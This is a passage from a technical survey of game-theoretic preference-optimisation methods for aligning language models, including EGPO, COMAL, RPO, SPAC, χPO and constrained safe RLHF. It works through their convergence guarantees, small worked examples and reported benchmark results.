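All the rates so far concern the regularised equilibrium. One way to recover the original game's guarantee is to make β so small that the two equilibria have nearly the same worst-case win rate. Zhou and colleagues do this for a uniform reference policy, where no policy has a divergence above log |Y|. The duality gap in the original game is then at most

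gap(π) ≤ gap_β(π) + 2β log |Y|.

Setting β = ε/(4 log |Y|) limits the penalty's contribution to the gap to ε/2, so training until gap_β is also at most ε/2 gives a total gap of at most ε. This takes on the order of 1/(ηε) updates, up to logarithmic factors, and the guarantee holds for the last policy.

For three responses and an exploitability of 0.01 (a gap of 0.02), the EGPO formula gives about 20,000 updates. The bounds proved in the preceding section give the same guarantee for mixtures sooner, after about 5,500 rounds of ordinary mirror descent or 270 of the optimistic version. EGPO's advantage here is that its guarantee applies to a single policy.

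The theorem assumes a uniform reference policy, which is a serious restriction for language models. A uniform distribution over 200-token responses produces strings of random tokens. With that reference, a gap of 0.02 would require a β of about two millionths. In practice the reference is a trained model, which the theorem does not cover.

Zhou and colleagues describe EGPO's finite-time guarantee for the last policy in the original game as unique among the algorithms they compare. The other papers do not state one, but it follows from their results. With a uniform reference, the exploitability of any policy π is at most

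β log |Y| + √( KL(π_β ‖ π)/2 ).

Setting each part to ε/2 turns a KL bound into a guarantee for the original game. Nash-MD then needs 64(log |Y|)²/ε⁴ updates, or nearly 8 billion for three responses and an exploitability of 0.01. Regularised mirror descent needs about 480,000 under Liu and colleagues' theorem. EGPO's published guarantee is much better than either in this small game, but it isn't the only one.

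### Back to the original game by replacing the reference

COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm) and MPO keep β fixed and update the reference policy. Each stage solves the regularised game, and the solution becomes the reference for the next stage. If the solution is the same as the stage's reference policy, the penalties have no effect at that point, so every response with nonzero probability under the policy has the same win rate against the policy. If the policy also gives every possible response nonzero probability, it is an equilibrium of the original game.

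Let π* be an equilibrium of the original game, π_ref the reference at the start of a stage and π_new the solution. The fixed-point equation gives

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_new) = KL(π_new ‖ π_ref) + [ P(π* ≻ π_new) − 1/2 ]/β.

Neither term on the right can be negative, so a stage never increases the distance from the equilibrium, and it reduces the distance whenever the policy changes. Ordinary mirror descent drifts away from the equilibrium because it uses win rates against the old policy. The solution of a stage depends on win rates against the new policy, which reverses the drift.

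In the A–B–C game, KL(π* ‖ π) is 0.143 for the uniform starting policy. One exact stage reduces it to 0.140 with β = 1, to 0.054 with β = 0.1 and to 0.001 with β = 0.01. Close to the equilibrium, a hundredfold reduction takes about 400 stages with β = 1 and about six with β = 0.1. A weaker penalty requires fewer stages but makes each one harder to solve.

Both papers prove that the sequence of solutions converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but the results are asymptotic and give no bound on the number of stages needed to bring the last policy within a given distance of that equilibrium. Their geometric rates apply only within a stage.

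Liu and colleagues also assume that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response that the initial policy can produce. This assumption fails whenever the only equilibrium puts all its probability on one response, although the method can still work. For example, if one of two responses is preferred 60% of the time, each stage multiplies its odds by exp(0.1/β), so its probability approaches 1. Wang and colleagues state their result without this assumption and require only that the first reference policy give every response positive probability.

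Solving each stage exactly is unrealistic, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell when a stage has reached its equilibrium. They replace the reference after a fixed number of updates, k, and show that these updates shrink the distance to the current stage's equilibrium by a factor of (1 + ηβ)^k. From this they conclude that the policies converge to the original equilibrium. They say that k should be large enough for a good approximation, but their theorem includes no minimum. It needs one because with k = 1 the reference always equals the current policy, and the method is ordinary mirror descent, whose last policy need not converge.

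The algorithm they run on language models departs further from the theorem. To save memory, it keeps one extra model as both reference and opponent, and replaces it every k updates. During a stage the policy therefore competes with a fixed opponent. With exact updates, the whole stage then amounts to one step of ordinary mirror descent, of size

(1 − (1 + ηβ)^(−k))/β.

This version has no guarantee for its last policy, however large k is. It may still train good language models, but the convergence theorem cannot explain why.

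### The comparison in the EGPO paper

The table is based on Zhou and colleagues' comparison of the theoretical guarantees of these methods and several earlier ones. T is the number of updates, and ε is the duality gap in the original game. The rates omit logarithmic factors.

| Method | Rate in the regularised game | Holds for the last policy | Updates to reach gap ε in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|
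| Online mirror descent | 1/T | no | 1/ε² |
| Nash-MD | (1 − ηβ)^T + η/β, or 1/T | yes | not provided |
| SPO and SPPO | not provided | no | 1/ε² |
| INPO | 1/T | yes | not provided |
| MPO | (1 + ηβ)^(−T) | yes | asymptotic only |
| ONPO | not provided | no | 1/ε |
| EGPO | (1 − ηβ)^T | yes | 1/ε |

The entries for Nash-MD, INPO and MPO match the theorems in the original papers, all of which bound the KL divergence of the last policy. The entry for SPO leaves out the faster rate that SPO achieves when one option beats all others by a clear margin.

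The table is wrong to list no last-iterate guarantee for online mirror descent in the regularised game. Zhou and colleagues define the method in their appendix by the same formula that INPO uses, and they leave INPO out of their experiments because they consider it a minor modification of mirror descent. Yet the table lists the guarantee for INPO. It also omits COMAL, a 2024 paper with a theorem showing that the last policy of this same update converges at a linear rate. The entries for online mirror descent, INPO and MPO therefore reflect what each group proved, not how fast the exact updates converge.

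## Saddle points against worst-case rewards and safety constraints

The two players in a preference game each choose a policy, and both policies are scored with the same preference function. Developers only have an estimate of that function, and a policy can exploit the errors in it. Some methods therefore let the opponent choose the reward or the preference probabilities, within limits set by the data. In other methods, the opponent chooses a single number, the size of the penalty for unsafe responses.

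### The opponent chooses the reward

Suppose, as in the earlier three-response example, that the stored data show only that a beats b. A reward model can then give the unjudged response c any score, and a high score pushes the policy towards c. The policy's score under the reward model can then rise while people like its responses less, which researchers call overoptimisation.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, guard against it with the objective

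max_π min_r { w E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) ] − wβ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + L(r) },

with y from π and y₀ from a fixed baseline policy. L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the stored comparisons, and the weight w (η in their notation) sets the degree of pessimism. The opponent gains by scoring the policy's responses low, but L(r) makes it pay for contradicting the data. The baseline is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Without it, the opponent could lower every score by the same amount at no cost.

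In the example, suppose scores lie between 0 and R and the baseline always gives a. A policy that also always gives a has a reward difference of zero whatever the opponent does. If the policy always gives c instead, the opponent can set r(a) = R and r(b) = r(c) = 0. No allowed reward fits the data better than this one, and it makes the policy's reward term −wR.

Solving the problem in this order would require finding a new worst-case reward for every candidate policy, so Liu and colleagues swap max and min. The swap is valid if the set of rewards is compact and the objective is "convex-like" in r. Convex-like means that for any two rewards and any weighting of them, the set contains a third reward whose objective value is, for every policy, no higher than the weighted average of the values for the two. A convex set of rewards, such as all bounded linear functions of some features, meets this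 second condition because the objective is a linear function of r plus a convex loss.

After the swap, the policy replies to a known reward, so the standard solution π_r ∝ π_ref exp(r/β) applies and the maximum is β log Z_r(x). This leaves

min_r { w E[ −r(x, y₀) + β log Z_r(x) ] + L(r) }.

The DPO substitution r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r cancels log Z_r in the first term and turns L(r) into the DPO loss. Apart from a constant, the result is

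L_RPO(π) = L_DPO(π) − wβ E[ log π(y₀|x) ].

The second term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the baseline's responses. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. Developers had already combined the two losses for practical reasons, and the derivation shows that the combination can be interpreted as a game against a reward function. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less probable. The SFT term counters this by pushing up the probability of the preferred response.

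### What the RPO theorem and experiments cover

The theorem compares the learned policy with any target policy that the data cover. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all candidate rewards, of the average error in reward differences between the target and the baseline to the root-mean-square error on the stored pairs. With N comparisons, the learned policy's shortfall in true reward relative to the target is of order C²/√N. The data need to cover only the target, which is a much weaker condition than global coverage.

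However, the constants are large because the bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)². If R = 5, the Bradley–Terry model can give the best response a 99.3% chance of beating the worst. If C and the term for the complexity of the reward class also both equal 1, the bound stays above 5, the most that any policy can fall short by, until N reaches about 30 million.

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about seven billion parameters entirely on stored responses. One started from a fine-tuned Mistral model and used UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts, and the other started from a fine-tuned Gemma model and used the smaller Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K. GPT-4 scored the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Preview compared the models' answers with its own.

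| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

On 150 held-out prompts from the training datasets, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. The standard error for 150 comparisons is about four percentage points, so neither result alone is clear evidence that RPO is better. RPO also kept the probability of the preferred responses much higher than DPO did. This effect was intended, and it was expected because the SFT term directly maximises that probability. The experiments measure final scores and one symptom of overoptimisation, but not the distance to a saddle point.

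### SPAC: the same opponent, met repeatedly

Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic*, keep the original order of play. In each round of SPAC, a critic finds the reward f_t that minimises the same mixture of fit to the data and score for the current policy, and the policy then takes a mirror-descent step:

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t exp(η f_t).

The critic's reward needs to be pessimistic only on average over the current policy's responses. Earlier methods were designed around a lower bound on the reward of every response, and nobody knows how to compute such a bound for a large network.

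To avoid storing a separate critic, Ji and colleagues write the reward in terms of the next policy, as DPO does. Let h_t be the log-ratio gap between the stored winner and loser, measured relative to π_t. Each round then minimises

(w/η) E[ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − log(π(y₀)/π_t(y₀)) ] − E[ log σ(h_t(π)/η) ],

where y is a new sample from π_t and y₀ is a stored response. The first part makes the model's own samples less probable relative to the stored ones, and the second is DPO with π_t as the reference. Setting w to zero for a single round gives DPO. When w is very large, the method becomes SPIN, an earlier form of self-play that trains a model to imitate demonstrations. SPAC combines stored prompts with on-policy responses, but no annotator ever judges the new responses. They show the critic where to be pessimistic and add no information about what people prefer.

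The theorem bounds the average shortfall of the policies from all T rounds, not the shortfall of the last policy. The error is of order 1/√n + 1/√T, where n is the number of comparisons. The theorem requires coverage of the optimal policy, and Ji and colleagues bound their coverage coefficient by the largest ratio π_opt/π_ref. This ratio can be very large for language models. It is 2^200 for the earlier policy that always gives the same 200-token response. The coefficient itself can be much smaller when the reward functions generalise well from one response to another. The theorem also assumes that the network can express the true reward, although the set of rewards it can express changes with π_t.

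Ji and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned Mistral model and ran three rounds, each with about 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They measured accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.10 |
| DPO | 61.95 |
| SPIN, rounds 1, 2, 3 | 62.68, 62.34, 60.57 |
| SPAC, rounds 1, 2, 3 | 63.05, 64.35, 64.47 |

All the runs used one random seed. The theory requires the weight on the data to grow as √n, which made training numerically unstable, so the researchers passed the first part of the loss through a log-sigmoid and set the weight to 1. They also scored each round's policy separately, although the theorem applies to the mixture. They took the small third-round gain and near-zero loss as signs that SPAC was close to convergence. But a log-sigmoid loss also approaches zero when the policy keeps widening the gaps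 between responses, so a low loss is weak evidence that the policy is near the saddle point.

### Why a KL penalty does not prevent overoptimisation

Standard RLHF and DPO already penalise departures from the reference policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this penalty is too weak, and they build a small example to prove it. With 100 comparisons, it has these four responses:

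| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward under the rival hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y₂ | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| y₃ | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| y₄ | 49% | 0 | 0 |

About 13% of the time, none of the 200 sampled responses is y₂ or y₃. The two hypotheses then fit the data equally well, and the developer may pick the wrong one. No method could find y₂ from this data, but a good method should at least do about as well as always giving y₁, which earns 0.5. The next table shows the exact policies under the wrong hypothesis, with one pair of columns for the KL penalty and another for the penalty that Huang and colleagues propose.

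| β | KL: share of y₃ | KL: true reward | Proposed: share of y₃ | Proposed: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 0.002 | 5% | 0.47 |

With β = 0.1, the KL-penalised policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy, whose reward is 0.255. A larger β prevents this collapse but leaves too much probability on y₄, and no value of β raises the true reward above about 0.42.

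The proposed penalty adds the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over responses from the reference. If a policy makes a response 100 times as probable as the reference does, the KL penalty each time the policy gives that response is log 100, or about 4.6, while the χ² penalty is proportional to 100. The χ² scale is appropriate because the error of a reward model fitted to reference samples can grow with the square root of this divergence when the model is applied to another policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the KL solution can multiply a response's probability by e^10, about 22,000, while the new penalty limits the factor to about 11, up to a constant.

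χPO changes one line of DPO's training procedure. DPO compares log z for the two responses, where z is π/π_ref, while χPO compares z + log z and clips the result. Huang and colleagues prove that about C log|Π|/ε² comparisons are enough to come within ε of any target policy, up to factors that depend on the reward range. Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and C is the target policy's average π/π_ref over its own responses. C is 2 for the policy that always gives y₁ and 200 for the one that always gives y₂.

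The same example is a problem for RPO. Without the KL term, a policy that moves first can secure 0.5 by always giving y₁. It can't secure more, because the opponent will pick whichever hypothesis makes the rare response the policy favours worthless. If the reward is chosen first, the policy can respond to it and get 1. The max and min therefore can't be swapped. The set of rewards isn't convex, because it contains two functions but not their average. RPO's loss corresponds to choosing the reward first, and the SFT term can't distinguish the two hypotheses because they treat the responses in the data identically. RPO can therefore return exactly the policies in the KL columns. Huang and colleagues extend the failure to every β with a more elaborate construction.

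For language models, the average of two DPO rewards corresponds to the normalised geometric mean of two policies, and there is no reason to expect that any setting of the network's weights reproduces that mean. The RPO guarantee, as it stands, therefore does not carry over to networks. But the example is a worst case with a tie chosen to be unfavourable, and it doesn't contradict RPO's modest benchmark gains.

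Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. They deliberately trained it for too long or with too weak a penalty. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the results are averages over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

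This experiment comes closer to testing the theory than a benchmark score does, because it varies the quantities that should cause overoptimisation. It supports the claim that χPO is more robust to them. At the usual setting in the first row, however, the difference is within the noise, so a developer who tunes DPO well and stops early would gain little by switching to χPO. The same β also doesn't give the two methods equal regularisation strength, because χPO adds a second penalty. The experiment does not include RPO.

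Coverage of a single policy is enough only when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, Huang and colleagues construct two preference games in which the data cover an equilibrium policy well, yet every algorithm has an expected exploitability of at least 1/32 in one of them, however many comparisons the data contain. Establishing that a policy is hard to beat requires knowing how the strongest competing policies would perform against it, and the data may contain none of their responses.

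### The opponent chooses the preferences

The methods so far assume that annotators report correct preferences, but too few of them. Two papers from 2026 allow for incorrect preferences.

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, take prompts from a fixed distribution and sample both responses from the current policy. Their opponent can move the win probability of every pair by up to ρ. Let p be the probability that the first response wins and h the log-ratio gap between the two. The expected DPO loss is

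−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh).

Raising p by a small amount changes the loss by −βh times that amount, because log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z. The opponent therefore shifts p by the full ρ in whichever direction increases the loss. The worst-case loss is the ordinary loss plus ρβ|h|, which can be computed without searching for the opponent's move.

For a given pair, minimising this sum amounts to shrinking the majority by ρ before fitting it. With ρ = 0.1, a 70% preference counts as 60%, and the policy ignores any preference between 40% and 60%. This is sensible when labels are doubtful, but it also discards real preferences held by narrow majorities.

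The total penalty is not convex even for simple policies, because the policy generates its own comparisons. Li and colleagues study policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features, with a finite set of responses. They prove that order 1/ε² queries bring the squared gradient norm of a smoothed objective below ε at a randomly chosen iterate. Small changes to the parameters at that iterate would barely improve the objective, but the iterate may not be a global optimum.

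Their simulation used 12 responses per prompt, seven features and ten seeds, with preferences biased towards a nuisance feature by up to 0.075.

| Training | Loss, true preferences | Loss, worst case | Average size of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |

Li and colleagues present this as a small sacrifice in exchange for stability. However, the untrained reference policy has h = 0 for every pair, so its loss is log 2 = 0.6931 under any preferences. It would match the robust policy in the first column and narrowly beat it in the second. The simulation confirms that the penalty reduces sensitivity, but these measures can't show that the robust policy learned anything useful from the comparisons.

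Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, add the same kind of doubt to the preference game. The policy faces a rival policy and a worst-case set of preference probabilities:

max_π min_π' min_P V_β(π, π').

V_β is the payoff of the regularised game, and P can be any set of probabilities whose KL divergence from the estimated ones, summed over all pairs of responses, is at most ρ. Ahmed and colleagues want to prevent what they call fragile consensus, in which the policy settles on a response whose lead could be noise. Suppose an estimated 51% prefer A to B. The ordinary equilibrium always gives A. With ρ = 0.0008, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 53%, so always giving A guarantees only a 49% win rate. Without the KL penalties, the robust solution gives A 75% of the time and guarantees 49.25%. This barely improves the worst case,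 but the policy now gives B, which an estimated 49% prefer, a quarter of the time.

The payoff multiplies the rival's policy by the preferences, so the minimising side's problem isn't convex and the usual minimax argument fails. Ahmed and colleagues replace the hard limit ρ on departures from the estimated preferences with a penalty of weight γ, which gives a game with four players: the policy, its rival, the preferences and γ. If preference probabilities are kept slightly away from 0 and 1, the new game's value is a lower bound on the original's, and the two differ by at most ργ_min, where γ_min is the smallest weight allowed. The proof needs γ_min to be at least 1/(4β), so a weak KL penalty makes the bound loose. With ρ = 0.0008, the possible difference is 0.002 for β = 0.1 but 0.2 for β = 0.001, which is too large to be useful for win rates near one half.

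The average of the policies converges at a rate of 1/√T in the four-player game. Ahmed and colleagues compared the robust policy with Nash-MD on small games, film-review continuation and summarisation. The robust policy had a better worst-case value on every prompt of the small games, and language-model judges preferred it in five of six summarisation set-ups. Ahmed and colleagues state that these experiments illustrate the method and do not verify any guarantee.

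### A price on unsafe responses

Sometimes the developer knows what the policy must avoid and wants a limit on how often it happens. With r for helpfulness, c for harm and b for the limit, adding a KL penalty to the earlier game against a constraint multiplier λ gives the Lagrangian

max_π min_(λ≥0) { E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ( E[c(x, y)] − b ) }.

For a fixed multiplier λ, this is standard RLHF with r − λc as the reward, so the solution is proportional to π_ref exp((r − λc)/β). The multiplier follows the rule

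λ_new = max(0, λ + α( measured harm − b )).

Suppose a prompt has a helpful but unsafe response with r = 1 and c = 1 and a refusal with r = 0 and c = 0. Let the reference policy be uniform, with β = 0.5, b = 0.1 and α = 2. At λ = 1 the penalty cancels the reward, so the policy gives the unsafe response half the time, which is 0.4 above the limit. λ therefore rises to 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, and the policy's best reply gives the unsafe response 16.8% of the time. The next update raises λ to 1.94 and lowers the share to 13.3%. The process settles at λ = 2.10, where the share equals the 10% limit.

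Slater's condition, which requires some policy to stay strictly below the limit, keeps λ finite at the saddle point. Suppose such a policy is below the limit by a slack s and scores J_s on helpfulness minus the KL penalty, while the solution scores J. Then λ is at most (J − J_s)/s. Always refusing has a slack of 0.1 here, and the bound is 2.6. If no policy had any slack, λ might have to rise forever.

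Safe RLHF is the best-known method of this kind. Annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and developers fit a reward model to one set of labels and a cost model to the other. PPO then trains the policy on newly sampled responses, while λ is adjusted according to the measured cost. Separate labels matter because an annotator who must pick one overall winner has to decide how to weigh harm against helpfulness, and the developer can't adjust that weighting later.

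One-shot dualisation avoids the alternation. Substituting the policy's best reply leaves a convex function of λ alone,

β E_x[ log E_ref[ exp((r − λc)/β) ] ] + λb,

and a program can estimate it from reference samples, find the minimum and then train the policy once. In the example it goes straight to λ = 2.10. The estimate becomes fragile when β is small. With β = 0.1, a sample whose adjusted reward is one point higher counts 22,000 times as much, so a few rare samples can decide the result.

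Primal–dual DPO keeps the alternation but uses no separate reward or cost model. It first applies ordinary DPO to helpfulness comparisons. A second, DPO-like stage then trains on harm comparisons, using the first model's log-ratios as rewards and adjusting λ throughout.

Alternation is risky because the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so small simultaneous steps can circle the saddle point, as in other bilinear games. The KL penalty damps only the policy updates. Near the solution of the two-response example, regularised mirror descent and the multiplier rule converge together if α times the variance of the cost (0.09) is less than β. This means α must be below 5.6 for β = 0.5 and below 0.11 for β = 0.01. With β = 0.01, α = 0.2 and a policy step of 1, the distance from the solution grows by 0.4% per update.

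An optimistic primal–dual update applies ONPO's idea by adding the latest change in each player's gradient to the gradient itself. With the same settings, the distance to the solution shrinks by 1.4% per update. The theorem for this method guarantees last-iterate convergence when each update changes the policy's probabilities exactly. For neural networks, it guarantees only that the policy and the multiplier reach a neighbourhood of the solution, because each imperfect fit adds error. For example, if an exact update removes 1% of the remaining distance and each imperfect fit adds 0.001, the distance stops falling at about 0.1.

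Testing such a theorem on a language model would require recording λ and the average cost throughout training and checking that both settle. Final helpfulness and safety scores aren't enough, because training may happen to stop at a good moment while the model is still swinging between too cautious and too permissive.

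## Stored prompts with newly sampled responses: sample bounds and controlled comparisons

In each round, most of the methods described so far draw prompts from a stored dataset but sample new responses from the current policy. The prompts stay fixed, and usually the preference model does too. The responses start to become outdated with the first update, because the updated policy would generate them with different probabilities. Preferences between two responses remain valid, since updating the policy doesn't change which text annotators prefer, but a win rate against the policy becomes outdated because the opponent has changed. In the A–B–C cycle, for example, A wins 60% of the time against a uniform policy but only 40% against a policy that always answers C. A fixed preference model can also become less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses used to fit that model.

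*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the sampling schedule by a number s. After every s updates, the program copies the latest weights to the model that generates responses. Training is fully online when s = 1 and semi-online when s = 5, 10 or 100. Iterative methods such as INPO generate new responses less often, once per round, for thousands of prompts at a time. Offline training never updates the generator. A larger s saves time because many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each update.

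### Covering every opponent

The convergence proofs for mirror descent and related methods assume the preference function is known. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ask how many comparisons are needed to learn it well enough to find the regularised equilibrium.

Their offline algorithm fits a preference function to n stored comparisons and keeps every candidate function that nearly agrees with the fit on the data. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case payoff over all opponents and all the remaining candidates. With probability 1 − δ, this policy's worst payoff in the regularised game falls short of 1/2 by at most

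4 √( 2 log(M/δ) C / n ),

where M is the number of candidate functions. The coverage coefficient C compares two errors of a candidate function. The first is its squared average error on comparisons between the equilibrium policy and some opponent, and the second is its mean squared error on the stored pairs. C is the largest ratio of the first to the second over all candidates and all opponents. If log(M/δ) = 10 and C = 1, a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes 32,000 comparisons. If C = 100, it takes 3.2 million.

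A small example shows why the data must cover the opponents too. Suppose the stored responses are a and b in equal numbers, and each beats the other half the time. A third response, c, is so rare under the reference policy that the data don't contain it. There are two possibilities:

| | a against c | b against c | An equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First case | wins 75% | always loses | always a |
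| Second case | always loses | wins 75% | always b |

In both cases the data cover an equilibrium policy very well, because the response it gives makes up half of the dataset. But the data are identical in the two cases, however many comparisons of a with b they contain, so no algorithm can determine which policy to choose. A policy that gives a and b equally often loses to c 62.5% of the time. The best compromise gives all three responses equally often, and some opponent still beats it 58% of the time. This is a simple instance of Huang and colleagues' impossibility result for general preferences.

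Ye and colleagues doubt that stored data can cover all the opponents of a language model. They cite an RLHF run in which the trained policy made its responses, on average, more than e^25 (72 billion) times as probable as the starting policy did. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7-billion and 2-billion-parameter versions of an instruction-tuned Gemma model. C is a different quantity that depends on how errors in the preference function carry over from one response to another. It could be much smaller than these figures, but nobody has shown that it is small.

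The online algorithm collects the missing comparisons. In each round, the main policy is the equilibrium of the preference function fitted so far. A second policy, the "enhancer", is used only to make the comparisons informative. It generates the responses whose results against the main policy are most uncertain given the data. The number of rounds, T, must be about twice the eluder coefficient, which measures how often a preference function fitted to all earlier comparisons can still mispredict new ones. Each round needs 18T log(2TM/δ)/ε² comparisons for at least one of the main policies to come within ε of the equilibrium value.

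With T = 20, ε = 0.1 and the same log(M/δ) = 10, this is about 490,000 comparisons per round and nearly 10 million altogether. The offline bound requires fewer unless C exceeds about 300. The online guarantee is valuable because it holds without any assumption about the stored responses, but it requires finding an equilibrium and the most informative opponent exactly in every round, and both problems are hard.

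### Why sampling from the current policy may not explore enough

INPO samples both responses from the current policy and has no separate explorer. A weak KL penalty does not remove the need for one, because responses that are extremely rare under the reference policy can still affect the equilibrium. In the example above, suppose the policy gives a and b equally often and c has reference probability q. Switching to c raises the opponent's win rate by 0.125 but incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/q). The opponent therefore benefits from switching whenever q is above e^(−0.125/β), which is one in 270,000 for β = 0.01 and one in 72 billion for β = 0.005. A model that samples from near the reference would need about 1/q attempts to find c.

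Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that this kind of problem can defeat INPO. They construct a game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that INPO produces keeps a duality gap above some constant as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4β)),

where n is the number of samples per round. For β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this means up to about 900 million samples. For β = 0.1 the condition never holds, so the result has no force there. It doesn't contradict INPO's convergence theorem, which assumes exact updates and therefore uses the win rates of responses that nobody has sampled.

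Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) adds a regularising term and an explorer policy to the mirror-descent regression. The term raises the probability of the model's own recent responses, which keeps each new policy close to the last. Several policies may fit the pairs collected so far about equally well, and the explorer generates the responses on which the current policy and one of these alternatives disagree most. With these additions, total regret grows roughly as √T and depends polynomially, rather than exponentially, on 1/β.

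The improved method is still far from practical. Round t compares each of t(t + 1) collected responses with t opponents, so 100 rounds take nearly 26 million comparisons. With β = 0.01, the bound on the average regret stays above 1 for more than 10^16 rounds, even if every other constant takes its most favourable value. Nan and colleagues also give a variant whose regret grows only as log T, but it needs a subroutine that solves the game exactly.

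DENPO, the version for language models, replaces the explorer with an approximation that takes little compute. In the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, with three runs per setting and four step sizes for both INPO and DENPO.

| Method and step size | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled, GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.6% | 36.4% |
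| INPO, smallest step | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| DENPO, smallest step | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| INPO, step 8 times larger | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, step 8 times larger | 47.9% | 55.1% |

DENPO tolerates large step sizes much better than INPO. The two perform about equally at the smallest step size tested, where INPO does best, and a still smaller one might have improved INPO's result. The runs don't separate the effect of exploration from that of the stabilising term, because DENPO adds both. A reward model supplied the feedback, so the preferences contained no cycles, and the scores don't show whether DENPO finds the rare opponents that motivated the theory.

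### Does it matter that responses are new?

Runs with new responses often differ from offline runs in other ways, and may get more labels, a better annotator or more updates. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, the online model beat the model trained by offline IPO 78% of the time and scored 17.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 9.4% for the offline model. But the offline model learned from one comparison of two responses per prompt, while the online procedure ran for three rounds, refitted its preference model on all the accumulated data in each round, and used a small tournament to find the best of four responses. The improvement may therefore be due to the new responses, the additional annotation or both.

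An earlier experiment controlled for this better. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same IPO loss, prompts and human comparisons for both kinds of training. The offline policy learned directly from the comparisons. The online policy learned from its own responses, judged by a preference model fitted to the same comparisons. The online runs therefore had many more labelled pairs, but no additional information from people. The paper measured win rates at each KL divergence from the starting model, using a separate preference model as a stand-in for the true preferences.

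On all four tasks (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and open-ended chat), online training reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same divergence. The researchers pooled many settings for the offline method and used only one for the online method, so uneven tuning doesn't explain the result. They first tested whether the stored responses were too narrow or too poor, but neither explained it. Offline training improved when its data came from a policy close to the starting model, which is roughly what online training uses in its first steps.

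In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared methods on small bandit problems, artificial language tasks and full-scale preference datasets. Sampling new responses helped most when the best responses were improbable under the reference policy, and offline supervised training could be enough when they were already likely. They also found that taking more updates on the same samples can partly replace drawing new ones, so a fair comparison has to control both.

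Lanchantin and colleagues varied the age of the responses directly by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO at several values of s. They did this separately for mathematics problems with checkable answers and for 1,000 chat prompts. The same reward model labelled the responses in every chat run.

| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 as judge | AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
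|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| s = 100 | 58.9% | – | – | – |
| s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| s = 5 | – | 78.7% | 58.5% | 49.8 |
| s = 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8% | 50.4 |

(The column headings in the paper's own chat table appear to be out of order. The arrangement here follows its error bars and a second table with some of the same results.)

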